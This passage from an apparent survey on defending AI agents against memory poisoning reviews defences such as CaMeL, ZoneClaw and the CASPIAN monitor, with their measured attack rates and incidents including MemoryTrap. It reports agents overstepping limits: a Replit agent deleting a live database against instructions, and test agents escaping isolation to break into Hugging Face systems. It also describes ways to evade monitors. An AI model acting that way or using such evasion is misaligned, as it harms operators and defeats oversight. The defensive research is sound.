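Models refused most often with the explicit warning, and less often with OpenClaw's neutral note than with no label. The agents also differ in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. In smaller tests that changed only the labels on agent messages, tool results and memories, Han found that marking untrusted content helped models recognize attacks. The memory test had only 20 runs with the label and 20 without. Leong's "not validated" mark had no such effect, so a label's effect may depend on the model or the wording.

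Labels can also become misleading as an attack progresses. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of a help-desk agent that investigates why a user called Bob cannot log in. A log entry from an outside address claims that Bob is a verified administrator. The agent accepts this claim, gives Bob administrator rights and saves "Bob has admin" to memory. The saved entry is now true, and a label that records only the immediate writer would correctly name the agent, so a later session would trust Bob. To catch this, the system would have to record that the agent's decision depended on the outside log entry and assign low trust to everything that followed from it.

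### Separating reading from deciding

Isolation inside an agent can keep untrusted text away from the part that makes decisions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that uses two models. One receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other has no tools and extracts values from documents, such as the amount on an invoice. The software that runs the program tracks each value's source and checks the value against a policy before each tool call. A document such as a supplier's guide could then provide a number but could not add or remove a step. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which labels data by trust and confidentiality and checks the labels before the agent acts.

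CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without them. Costa and colleagues also tested FIDES on AgentDojo. Nothing carries over between AgentDojo tasks, so these tests do not cover a false rule stored during an earlier task. If persistent memory is added to such a design, a stored rule can shape the plan when the planning model reads memory, but the agent loses much of what it has learned when the model does not.

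In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that denying outside content any authority prevents an agent from learning from its surroundings. They first tested how memory affects an agent's behavior by placing a harmless writing habit in OpenClaw's memory. The agent adopted the habit in 14 of 30 tasks, although no user had asked for it.

ZoneClaw divides OpenClaw's memory into three zones. The policy zone holds the user's rules, and no part of the agent can edit it. The trusted zone holds facts and procedures that may guide actions. Anything from emails, forums or websites goes into the untrusted zone, together with its source. Four roles, each with its own context, handle the zones:

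- The planner divides up the user's request and does not read the untrusted zone.
- The observer reads outside content and records it in the untrusted zone, but cannot send or change anything outside the agent.
- The gatekeeper compares untrusted claims with the other two zones and is the only role that can promote a claim to the trusted zone.
- The executor carries out the task and does not read the untrusted zone.

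Harrow Paper's rule would enter the untrusted zone and stay there unless the gatekeeper promoted it. The agent could still report the guide's contents, but the executor would not use the rule when paying invoices.

Ma and colleagues compared ZoneClaw with four other defences, which they adapted to persistent memory. Their attacks used emails, posts and listings to make the agent store one of four instructions in memory: send copies of emails to an outsider, copy chat updates to another channel, trust a fake documentation site, or buy from a fake seller. The table shows the number of successful attacks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, combining runs where a user started the first task and runs where a schedule did.

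| Defence | Email copy | Chat copy | False site | False seller | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21/30 | 28/30 | 30/30 | 18/30 | 71/120 |
| Monitor on memory writes (Watcher) | 8/30 | 26/30 | 22/30 | 26/30 | 67/120 |
| Rules on tool calls (ClawGuard) | 0/30 | 28/30 | 29/30 | 15/30 | 66/120 |
| Comparison with the user's request hidden (MELON) | 18/30 | 27/30 | 29/30 | 23/30 | 67/120 |
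| Separate reader and actor (PrivSep) | 1/30 | 22/30 | 21/30 | 16/30 | 67/120 |
| ZoneClaw | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 114/120 |

Completion is low in most rows partly because a false site or seller makes the answer given to the user wrong. ClawGuard again shows the limit of permissions. It stopped every copy to an outside email address but almost none to a chat channel that looked internal. PrivSep, like CaMeL, separates the part that reads from the part that acts, but half of the attacks still succeeded because the reader passes on a structured summary, which can still contain a false procedure.

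ZoneClaw stored the false claims in its untrusted zone in 119 of 120 runs, so it did not succeed by discarding them. It also stopped every attack on GPT-5.5, but 6 of 240 attacks on GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded.

### How far the zones hold

Ma and colleagues ran two tests with attackers who knew the design. In the first, the attacker's email also supplied false evidence of approval. In the second, the attacker split the claim into parts that were each harmless on their own. ZoneClaw stopped all 15 attacks in each test. Without a defence, 11 of 15 succeeded in the first test and all 15 in the second. Because each test had only 15 attempts, either attack's true success rate against ZoneClaw could be as high as 20% (95% interval 0% to 20%). Both tests used the email-copy attack on Sonnet 4.6, with no automated search for a version that could get past ZoneClaw.

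Ma and colleagues removed parts of the system to test which ones helped prevent attacks. Attacks succeeded in 50 of 60 runs without a defence, and in 39 when the system kept the four roles but did not distinguish between zones. When the system copied every observation into the trusted zone, attacks succeeded in 34 runs. A gatekeeper that could not consult trusted memory promoted the false claim in 46 runs, but only five attacks succeeded because the executor usually did not act on the claim.

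The gatekeeper is still a language model making a judgement. In a test with only harmless emails, it promoted all three new facts in each of 30 runs, including a project code name that trusted memory was unlikely to contain already. So it seems to check new facts for conflict with trusted memory, not for confirmation. It would probably refuse Harrow Paper's rule if the trusted zone held the company's two-signature policy, but the rule might pass if nobody had recorded that policy, because it would conflict with nothing.

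ZoneClaw used the model less than any of the other defences, but it is slower because its roles work one after another. Some tasks failed when the planner handed them to the executor. The prototype separates the roles through their contexts and tool settings, with a few extra blocks in the agent's software. It does not use the operating system's access controls, so an attacker who gained control of the software could reach every zone.

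The agent that keeps the supplier records must also treat the finance agent's weekly report as either trusted or untrusted. If it trusts the report, it accepts the false rule on the finance agent's authority. If it treats every report as untrusted, somebody must approve each routine update before the supplier records change. Sharma suggests requiring one agent to sign its output before another stores it, but that signature would identify the finance agent, not Harrow Paper.

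## Experiments with monitoring, human approval and rollback

A monitor that logs both the finance agent and the supplier-records agent can link their actions, from reading Harrow Paper's guide to changing the supplier records. The sequence is suspicious even though each step is ordinary. An input filter can't detect this because it checks one text at a time.

Whether a monitor prevents harm depends on when it acts. If it holds the payment while it checks the sequence, it can stop the money from leaving the account. If it raises an alarm after the payment, the company can stop the next one and correct the supplier records, but the first £4,800 has already left the account.

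### Sequences across steps and sessions

Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, describes a telltale sequence of tool calls in attacks that make an agent email data to an outsider. If the agent looks up the recipient through a visible memory tool, it has to call that tool before the email tool for the attack to succeed. A monitor could recognise this sequence and hold the email before it is sent.

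The sequence appears only in some agents. HERMES loads its memory without calling a tool, and an agent that finds the planted text through document search doesn't call the memory tool either. The sequence can also occur in harmless work, such as when an agent looks up a colleague's address before writing to her. A company would probably need a further condition, such as a recipient the user has never mentioned.

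In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes work with Hadis Karimipour at the University of Calgary on 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, which are records of an agent's steps. The four types of attack were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Evaluations of individual steps alone could miss slow drift and backdoor triggers until their effects appeared in later interactions.

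A backdoor might be a stored note that a certain person's requests are already approved, which has no effect until that person makes a request. Slow drift might raise the limit for single-signature invoices from £500 to £5,000 in 45 steps of £100. A monitor that compares each limit with the previous one would detect only £100 increases, but comparing it with January's limit would reveal the tenfold rise. The Calgary finding covers when attacks become visible in simulations, but not how many of them such a monitor would catch.

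### How CASPIAN detects a cascade

Venkatesh and colleagues built CASPIAN to detect cascades while they are still spreading, by measuring how strongly agents influence one another. It watches four channels: messages, shared memory, tool results, and execution data such as running time, errors and the amount of text processed. For each pair of agents and each channel, it estimates after every turn

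influence of i on j = I(uᵢ ; vⱼ | hⱼ),

where uᵢ describes what agent i has just sent, vⱼ describes what agent j has just done, and hⱼ is a running average of what j did before. I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another once a third is known. If the supplier-records agent updates addresses every Monday regardless of what the finance agent writes, the influence is close to zero. If it starts exempting suppliers from the second signature after reading the weekly report, the influence is high.

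Venkatesh and colleagues call this influence causal, meaning only that one agent's activity helps predict another's. CASPIAN never changes a message to test its effect, so two agents that react to the same new email could appear to influence each other.

CASPIAN combines the channels into a matrix with one row and one column per agent, then computes its two largest singular values, λ₁ ≥ λ₂, which measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence in the group. During normal work, λ₁ stays well above λ₂. In a cascade, the total and λ₁ both grow, but λ₂ grows proportionally faster, so the gap g = 1 − λ₂/λ₁ shrinks. CASPIAN gives a first warning when all three changes happen in the same turn.

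It confirms the cascade immediately if a route of strong influence connects the agents and the pattern also changes abruptly or spreads across channels. Otherwise it waits 1/g turns, rounded up and counting the first, which is four turns when g = 0.3. It then confirms the cascade if the warning held for at least half of those turns and the pattern changed abruptly or crossed channels at least once.

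CASPIAN adds up each agent's influence on the others at the first warning and picks the agent with the largest sum as the origin of the cascade. If the warning comes only after the supplier-records agent has started to influence three others, CASPIAN may pick that agent instead of the finance agent. It also picks an amplifier, which sends out the most influence relative to what it receives, and a bridge, which receives and passes on a lot of influence.

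### Detection rates, false alarms and delay

Venkatesh and colleagues ran 558 attack scenarios and 169 harmless ones from TAMAS and ACIArena on each of four frameworks, for 2,908 runs. Overall, CASPIAN detected 79% of attacks at a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless runs. Its live alarm caught 74% within five turns. The ranges below cover three types of attack and both benchmarks, and the last two columns include only successful cascades.

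| Framework | Attacks detected at 5% false positives | Live alarm within five turns | Origin identified correctly | Turns from onset to confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 81–89% | 76–83% | 83–86% | 1.5–1.8 |
| CrewAI | 78–87% | 72–80% | 79% | 1.7–2.1 |
| MetaGPT | 72–78% | 63–69% | not reported | not reported |
| LLM Debate | 72–76% | 72–79% | 73–74% | 2.4–2.7 |

On AutoGen, CASPIAN detected 87% of attacks overall at the 5% threshold. A language model that judged the complete run afterwards detected 71%, the best existing detector based on the network of agents detected 65%, and PromptArmor detected 36%. CASPIAN's reported figure for LLM Debate in the same comparison is 84%, which cannot be an average of the separate LLM Debate results because none of them is above 76%.

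The 5% false positive rate applies to a score calculated over a complete run. Venkatesh and colleagues give no false positive rate for the live alarm, which uses different rules. In LLM Debate, the live alarm caught more attacks in five turns than the score did over whole runs, so it may also raise more false alarms there. Even at 5%, a company running 1,000 harmless group tasks a day would get about 50 false alarms daily.

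At the same threshold, CASPIAN detected 61% of attacks when it monitored only messages and 75% when it also monitored memory and tool results. Execution data accounted for most of the remaining gain. A monitor without access to execution logs would detect fewer attacks, which matters when some of the agents belong to another company.

CASPIAN adds less than a third of a second to each turn, but confirmation takes longer. Turns in successful attacks lasted about 19 seconds on average in TAMAS and 30 in ACIArena, so the delays in the table amount to roughly 27 to 81 seconds. That may be soon enough to keep a false rule from reaching a whole department's agents, but it may be too late to stop a payment or an email, which takes only one turn.

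Automatically shutting down the agent that CASPIAN identified as the origin would stop the wrong agent in 14% to 27% of cascades. CASPIAN correctly identified the origin, amplifier and bridge together in only 33% to 51% of cascades. Venkatesh and colleagues did not test a response to the alarm, so their detection rates don't measure how many cascades would be blocked. They also did not test attackers who adapt to the monitor, for example by spreading influence slowly enough to avoid triggering a warning.

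### When the logs seem to blame the model

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Misattribution Gap* that investigators looking for the cause of an alarm will often blame the model when the fault is in its memory. They built a system of three agents that share a document store. The first retrieves company policies, the second summarises them, and the third writes a report for executives. The attacker uploads one document that reads like a compliance policy and leads the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the real rules keep out of such reports. After each session the agents save their output to the store, which can reinforce the false policy.

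The study checked 70 such documents at upload, at retrieval and in the final report. AprielGuard, a classifier trained on memory poisoning, and Granite Guardian, another classifier, returned "safe" at every checkpoint. According to the paper's abstract, all four classifiers tested did so, but the detailed results contradict this. Llama Guard 3 flagged 20% of the final reports, while WildGuard flagged 30% of them and 14% of the documents at upload.

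In simulations of 20 sessions, the share of outputs without a violation fell to 19% of its starting level within five sessions and stayed near that level. The amount of harm this represents depends on how violations are counted, since a search for the identifier's name found it in 19% of outputs, while a language model acting as judge found a violation in 88%.

Ahad and colleagues then gave 64 cases to three existing methods for tracing failures from logs. One attributed every failure to the model. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to memory, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. An organisation that followed the first method would retrain the model, leave the document in the store, and probably find the identifiers in its reports again.

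The warning is sound, but the study did not retrain a model to confirm it. Its proof that a poisoned memory and a badly trained model can produce identical logs holds only when investigators examine the model's behaviour without changing its memory. Running the agents again without the suspect memories would usually distinguish the two causes. The main test model also recorded its reasoning, which cited the planted document as its authority in 59 of 65 cases. An investigator who read the reasoning and checked who had uploaded the document would have had a good lead.

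### Finding or disarming the planted document

Ahad and colleagues tested three defences that act at different times. Counterfactual Composition Testing is used after harm has occurred. It removes one stored entry at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and reruns the task until the violation disappears. It identified the planted document in 21 of the 24 scenarios where the violation could be reproduced (88%; 95% interval 69% to 96%). It flagged no documents in 14 harmless scenarios, but with so few scenarios, the false positive rate could still be as high as 22%.

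The reruns take a lot of compute. *DriftGuard* (2026), a proposal for detecting harmful memories while the agent works, points out that testing K retrieved memories this way takes K replays, each of which regenerates the agent's actions. If the harmful memory is tenth on the list and each test needs three runs, the search takes 30 runs, all of which need harmless stand-ins for the payment and email tools. Removing one entry at a time also fails when either of two entries is enough to cause the harmful action. If the false signature rule is in both the finance agent's memory and a shared policy store, the agent can still follow it after one copy is deleted.

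Retrieval Concentration Monitoring looks for entries that come up in answer to very different queries. It perfectly separated the planted documents from the harmless ones, none of which came up for more than one of the three agents' queries. In 25 attempts at evasion, no document both escaped detection and still worked as an attack. However, the published scores are hard to trust because they range from 1.48 to 1.54, and the paper's formula cannot give a score above 1.5 with three queries.

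The monitor would also miss Harrow Paper's rule, which comes up only when the agent pays one supplier. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that several narrow documents, each aimed at one agent, would evade the monitor. A real company-wide policy might come up for every agent and trigger a false alarm.

The third defence, Memory-Persistent Information-Flow Control, can prevent the first violation. It labels uploaded documents as external and keeps the label with the memory entry. Whenever an agent retrieves the entry, the defence uses fixed patterns to remove instructions about which data fields to include. It blocked 107 of 110 attacks. In 101 of the same 110 cases, FIDES, the labelling system by Costa and colleagues, lost its label between sessions and the attack succeeded.

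The patterns fit this attack closely. They would need to be extended to cover signatures, and a reworded instruction could get past them. A summary of the document would enter the store with an internal label, a weakness that other provenance records share.

### Human approval

A person who must approve each payment can stop the first harmful one. The confirmation step did well in the Purdue test, but a test runner carried out the attacks. The result is therefore better evidence that the agent waited for an answer than that a busy employee would have answered correctly.

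People who receive many approval requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Suppose a manager is asked to approve 200 payments a day, reads 30 of the requests properly and recognises 80% of the harmful ones among those 30. If the harmful payment is equally likely to be any of the 200, the manager would stop it only 12% of the time (30/200 × 0.8). If the company asked about only the 30 riskiest payments, and the harmful one was among them, the manager would stop it 80% of the time by reading the same number of requests.

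The approval rate for permission prompts is a poor measure of this fatigue. When one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them and a reviewer who never reads approves 100%. A company can tell the two apart by mixing known harmful requests into the real ones and counting how many get approved.

Even a careful reader can approve a harmful request if it repeats the false memory. "Pay Harrow Paper £4,800; company policy requires one signature" gives the manager no reason to refuse. Adding "Rule taken from a Harrow Paper document three weeks ago" would give the manager a reason, but the system can add that line only if it kept the rule's provenance. Asking for approval when the agent saves the rule shows the user the source, but no money is at stake yet and the rule looks routine.

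### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker automatically stops the agent when a count or score passes a limit. The Purdue test does not show how much a breaker helps, because an injection detector was running at the same time.

A daily limit on total payments caps the loss in any one day. If the payment tool allows at most £20,000 of single-signature payments a day, four payments of £4,800 go through and the fifth is blocked. An attacker who sends one such invoice a day never reaches the limit, just as slower requests got past the rate limits on Maiorano's test servers. A lower limit would catch this attacker sooner but would also interrupt more legitimate work.

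The limit could instead be set on a monitor's score, so that an alarm from CASPIAN would pause every agent in the group. The pause would come a turn or two after the cascade began, and each false alarm would stop harmless work. With either limit, the false rule is still in memory when staff restart the agents, and the next invoice from Harrow Paper triggers the same payment.

### Restoring memory

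Restoring an earlier copy of the memory removes the rule only if the copy predates it. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from the security company Forcepoint in which hidden text on a web page becomes a "fact" that an agent trusts in unrelated tasks weeks later. A company that keeps copies for seven days would have only poisoned ones by then. If the company had kept older copies and the finance agent saved 40 entries each working day, going back three weeks would discard 600 entries to remove one.

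Deleting only the harmful entry avoids that loss, but Ahad and colleagues' results suggest that deletion does not always restore good behaviour. In three of their scenarios, gpt-oss-20b kept including patient identifiers after the planted document was deleted, in all six repetitions of the experiment. They attribute this to clinical vocabulary that had built up in the agents' saved outputs. However, the model sometimes included identifiers without any attack, so the three cases may reflect its usual behaviour as much as damage left by the document. Restoring the whole store to a date before the upload and rerunning the task would help to separate the two explanations, but they tested only the removal of single entries.

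When a false rule has spread, staff have to restore every store that received it to a version from before the rule arrived. Otherwise the finance agent could read the rule again in a supplier record and save it a second time. Staff could use CASPIAN's reconstruction of a cascade's route to find which stores to check. However, the overlap between its three most likely routes and the real ones was 0.63 to 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match, so staff who cleaned only the agents on those routes could leave a copy of the rule behind.

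## What has been seen in deployed systems

If Harrow Paper's rule cost a real company £4,800, outsiders would hear of it only if somebody noticed the payment, traced it to the agent's memory and published the case. Blocked attempts would seldom become public, so nobody can calculate a defence's block rate from known incidents. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts, a filter stops 900, and companies notice and report 5% of the 100 that get through. The public record then contains five incidents. At the same reporting rate, it would also contain five if attackers had made 200 attempts and the filter had stopped half.

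Observed cases can still show which attacks people try outside the laboratory and where developers choose to fix flaws. They also reveal routes into memory that the experiments did not cover.

Many poisonings probably go unexplained even after a user complains. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a case on GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent that writes research reports. One report contained false information, while the user's other reports were fine. The agent's log ruled out a false statement by the model and an altered web page, leaving the agent's document collection as the remaining possible source. But the log did not record which function call had loaded the bad document. The source code had 1,895 calls that might have brought in outside text, and the log eliminated only 377. Checking the other 1,518 by hand would take hours.

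Cai and colleagues built a tool that narrowed the search to the one correct call in each of eight attack incidents. It covers agents whose order of steps is fixed in their code, so it does not cover the finance agent, which chooses each step as it goes.

### Advertising in assistants' memories

The clearest evidence that people attempt memory poisoning comes from Microsoft (2026). Its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts that tried to plant promotional instructions. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. Each link, typically behind a button offering an AI summary, opened an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asked for the summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security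 products. Several of the prompts promoted sites that give health or financial advice.

Microsoft counted 50 distinct prompts, not emails or clicks, and does not say how many people received or followed the links. Its review also missed buttons on web pages that nobody had sent by email. The true number of attempts was therefore higher, perhaps much higher.

It is not known how many of these attempts worked. Microsoft says only that their effect varied between assistants and over time. Its post shows a planted entry in an assistant's saved memories, but the demonstration uses a fictional website. The finance chief in the post who signs a contract worth millions on poisoned advice is also fictional. The post documents no real user who received a changed recommendation.

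All 50 prompts carried a strong signal, such as "remember" or "in future conversations". Microsoft advises security teams to look for links containing words like these. That search would easily find such prompts, but it would miss one that only described a company as the market leader. If Microsoft's own review relied on similar keywords, finding no weak-signal prompts among the 50 is not evidence that they are rare.

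The prompts also reached the assistant in the user's own message, where a filter on documents and tool results would not look. Microsoft lists four protections in its Copilot assistant:

- a filter for known injection patterns, which acts at entry;
- a separation between the user's instructions and outside content, also at entry, which helps here only if the system records that a link supplied the prompt;
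- a page where users can see and delete saved memories, which acts after the write and only if they look;
- continuous monitoring for new kinds of attack.

In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. It does not say which protection was responsible, so the fix could have acted either when the input entered the system or when it was written to memory.

### MemoryTrap

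Researchers at Cisco found a way to poison the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and named the attack MemoryTrap. A developer asks the agent to set up an unfamiliar software project and agrees when it offers to install the packages the project needs. A script in the installation then rewrites the agent's memory files and some of its settings.

At the time, Claude Code copied the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, so the planted text had the authority of standing instructions in every project and after every restart. Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to begin each reply with a set phrase, and the agent obeyed it every time. With more harmful text in memory, the agent advised a user to store a secret access key directly in shared source code and gave no warning.

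Neither an input filter nor a check on what the model decides to save could have stopped this write, because the script changed the memory files directly, without the planted text passing through the model first. Human approval was in place, but the developer approved what looked like a routine installation.

Anthropic's fix, in version 2.1.50, removed user memories from the system prompt. This gives memory contents less authority when they are retrieved, but it doesn't stop a script from writing to memory or delete bad entries. Cisco says the change significantly reduces the risk from this route but gives no success rate before or after it. Leong's experiments are a reason for caution, because most of the models tested followed a false email rule they had read through an ordinary memory tool. One of the Cisco researchers, writing for OWASP, calls the fix the right one for the route they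 found and asks how many other products still trust stored text in the same way.

Anthropic told Cisco that it treats a machine's user, and any script running with the user's rights, as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking what they install. On that view, the write to the agent's memory was legitimate, which may be why the fix addressed a later step in the attack. A company could prevent such writes by installing software in an isolated environment with no access to the agent's memory.

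In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco's Idan Habler warns that one poisoned entry can spread to other users and to subagents, the helpers an agent starts for part of a task. Cisco's account shows MemoryTrap spreading across one user's projects and sessions, but not to a second user. Habler's recommended controls include an expiry date for memories. If the finance agent's entries had expired after two weeks, the false signature rule would have been gone before the invoice arrived in the third week, but so would any useful entry that nobody had renewed.

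### A registry of incidents

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued 487 events involving AI agents that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures, court records and the press, and merged reports of the same event. Every record must include a source and a word-for-word quotation from it, which confirms that the source made the claim but doesn't show that the claim is true.

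Of these records, 451 fall within the scope of OWASP's list for agents. A record gets the memory-poisoning code if corrupted stored text affected the agent later, and the cascading-failure code if a fault spread beyond its origin, for example to another agent or session. A poisoned entry that affected a later session could meet both conditions, so adding the totals for the two codes could count the same event twice. Records commonly have more than one code, and the 451 records have 964 codes in total.

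A human curator had already assigned at least one of the codes in 271 of the records. Fixed rules assigned all the codes in another 175, and the curators set codes by hand in 5 to override the rules. A second person could see the curator's original labels while reviewing them, so agreement between the two is less informative. For these reasons, Kumar and colleagues reject using code totals to estimate how common or serious a risk is. The registry's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), is less consistent. It warns that "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked," but also suggests using the data to test whether one category accounts for most real attacks.

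That warning matters because of how the events became public. The last two columns of the table exclude physical machines, cases where the AI was only the target, and cases where a person acted on the AI's output.

| How the event became public | All records | With real harm | Generative AI agent acted | With real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or misuse seen in the wild | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
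| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Vulnerability disclosed to the developer | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 336 | 81 |

Of the 336 records in the narrower group, 72% are vulnerabilities or demonstrations, and these account for only 3 of the 81 cases of real harm. A single website supplied 75 of the records. Excluding them would raise the share with real harm from 24% to 31% without any change in how dangerous the agents are.

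Counts of security advisories have the same weakness. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports 57 advisories for the workflow tool n8n and 22 for Claude Code. Those figures depend on the number of flaws, but also on how closely people examine each product and how readily its developers publish advisories. The article also attributes most of the incidents in an OWASP survey to prompt injection. If so, input filters are worth having even though they miss many memory attacks.

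Of the 81 harmful events in the narrower group, 34 (42%) had no attacker, so there was no hostile text for a filter to find. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to leave it alone. Denying the agent write access during the freeze would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent concluded. The 42% figure covers only published cases, though, and companies may be more willing to report an accident than a break-in.

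The registry has a field for how safeguards performed, but the sources for 390 of the 487 records contain no information on this. Kumar and colleagues note that successful controls are seldom reported. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could have influenced what they collected and how they coded it.

### Spread among real agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability used a shared software store as a message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other, according to Globaia's *Real-world incident record*. Agents in the test also broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Incident Database attributes the incident to OpenAI's own models, which had got past the network limits of their test environment, so it was not memory poisoning by an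 outsider.

The incident is evidence about isolation rather than filters. Wu and colleagues had found similar unintended channels in public test set-ups, but they had to supply the address themselves, whereas the OpenAI agents found and used one without that help.

### Warnings and known attacks

Demonstrations on commercial products predate MemoryTrap. TechRadar notes that memory poisoning had worked against ChatGPT and Gemini, among others, before the security company Forcepoint issued its warning in August 2026. Such demonstrations prove that an attack was possible on the version tested, but not that criminals used it or that it would still work.

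Forcepoint based its warning on a proof of concept, which IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes. The proof of concept planted the claim that a fake company was the official provider for emergency travel bookings. This is closer to a weak-signal attack than the promotional prompts Microsoft found were. No published count shows how often anyone has tried it on real users. The University of Calgary research behind the warning in Homeland Security Newswire used simulated attacks.

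David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, says in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) that researchers are still the main people demonstrating the technique and that attackers do not yet use it widely. Cai and colleagues did not survey attacks themselves, but the examples they cite from commercial agents fit this assessment. They cite formal vulnerability reports for prompt injection and red-team exercises for memory poisoning.

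Kasabji's assessment is compatible with Microsoft's finding, because the 31 companies were advertising, not stealing. It is weaker evidence that criminals have not used memory attacks, because a successful attack takes effect long after the harmful text arrives, and a victim may record the loss as an ordinary agent mistake. The assessment is probably right about large-scale campaigns, which would be hard to miss, but less reliable about attacks on a few well-chosen targets.

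TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, from late November 2026, reports that security researchers at NebuSec could read and change everything that Meta's assistant Muse had stored about a user. They had Muse export a specially made web page as a document, which let them run their own code on the machine where the assistant works. Meta fixed the flaws before NebuSec published them, and there is no evidence that anyone else had used them. The fix acted at entry, by closing the route to the machine. As with MemoryTrap, the researchers changed the memory by running code, without having to persuade the model to save anything, so even a perfect detector of suspicious memory requests would have missed the attack.
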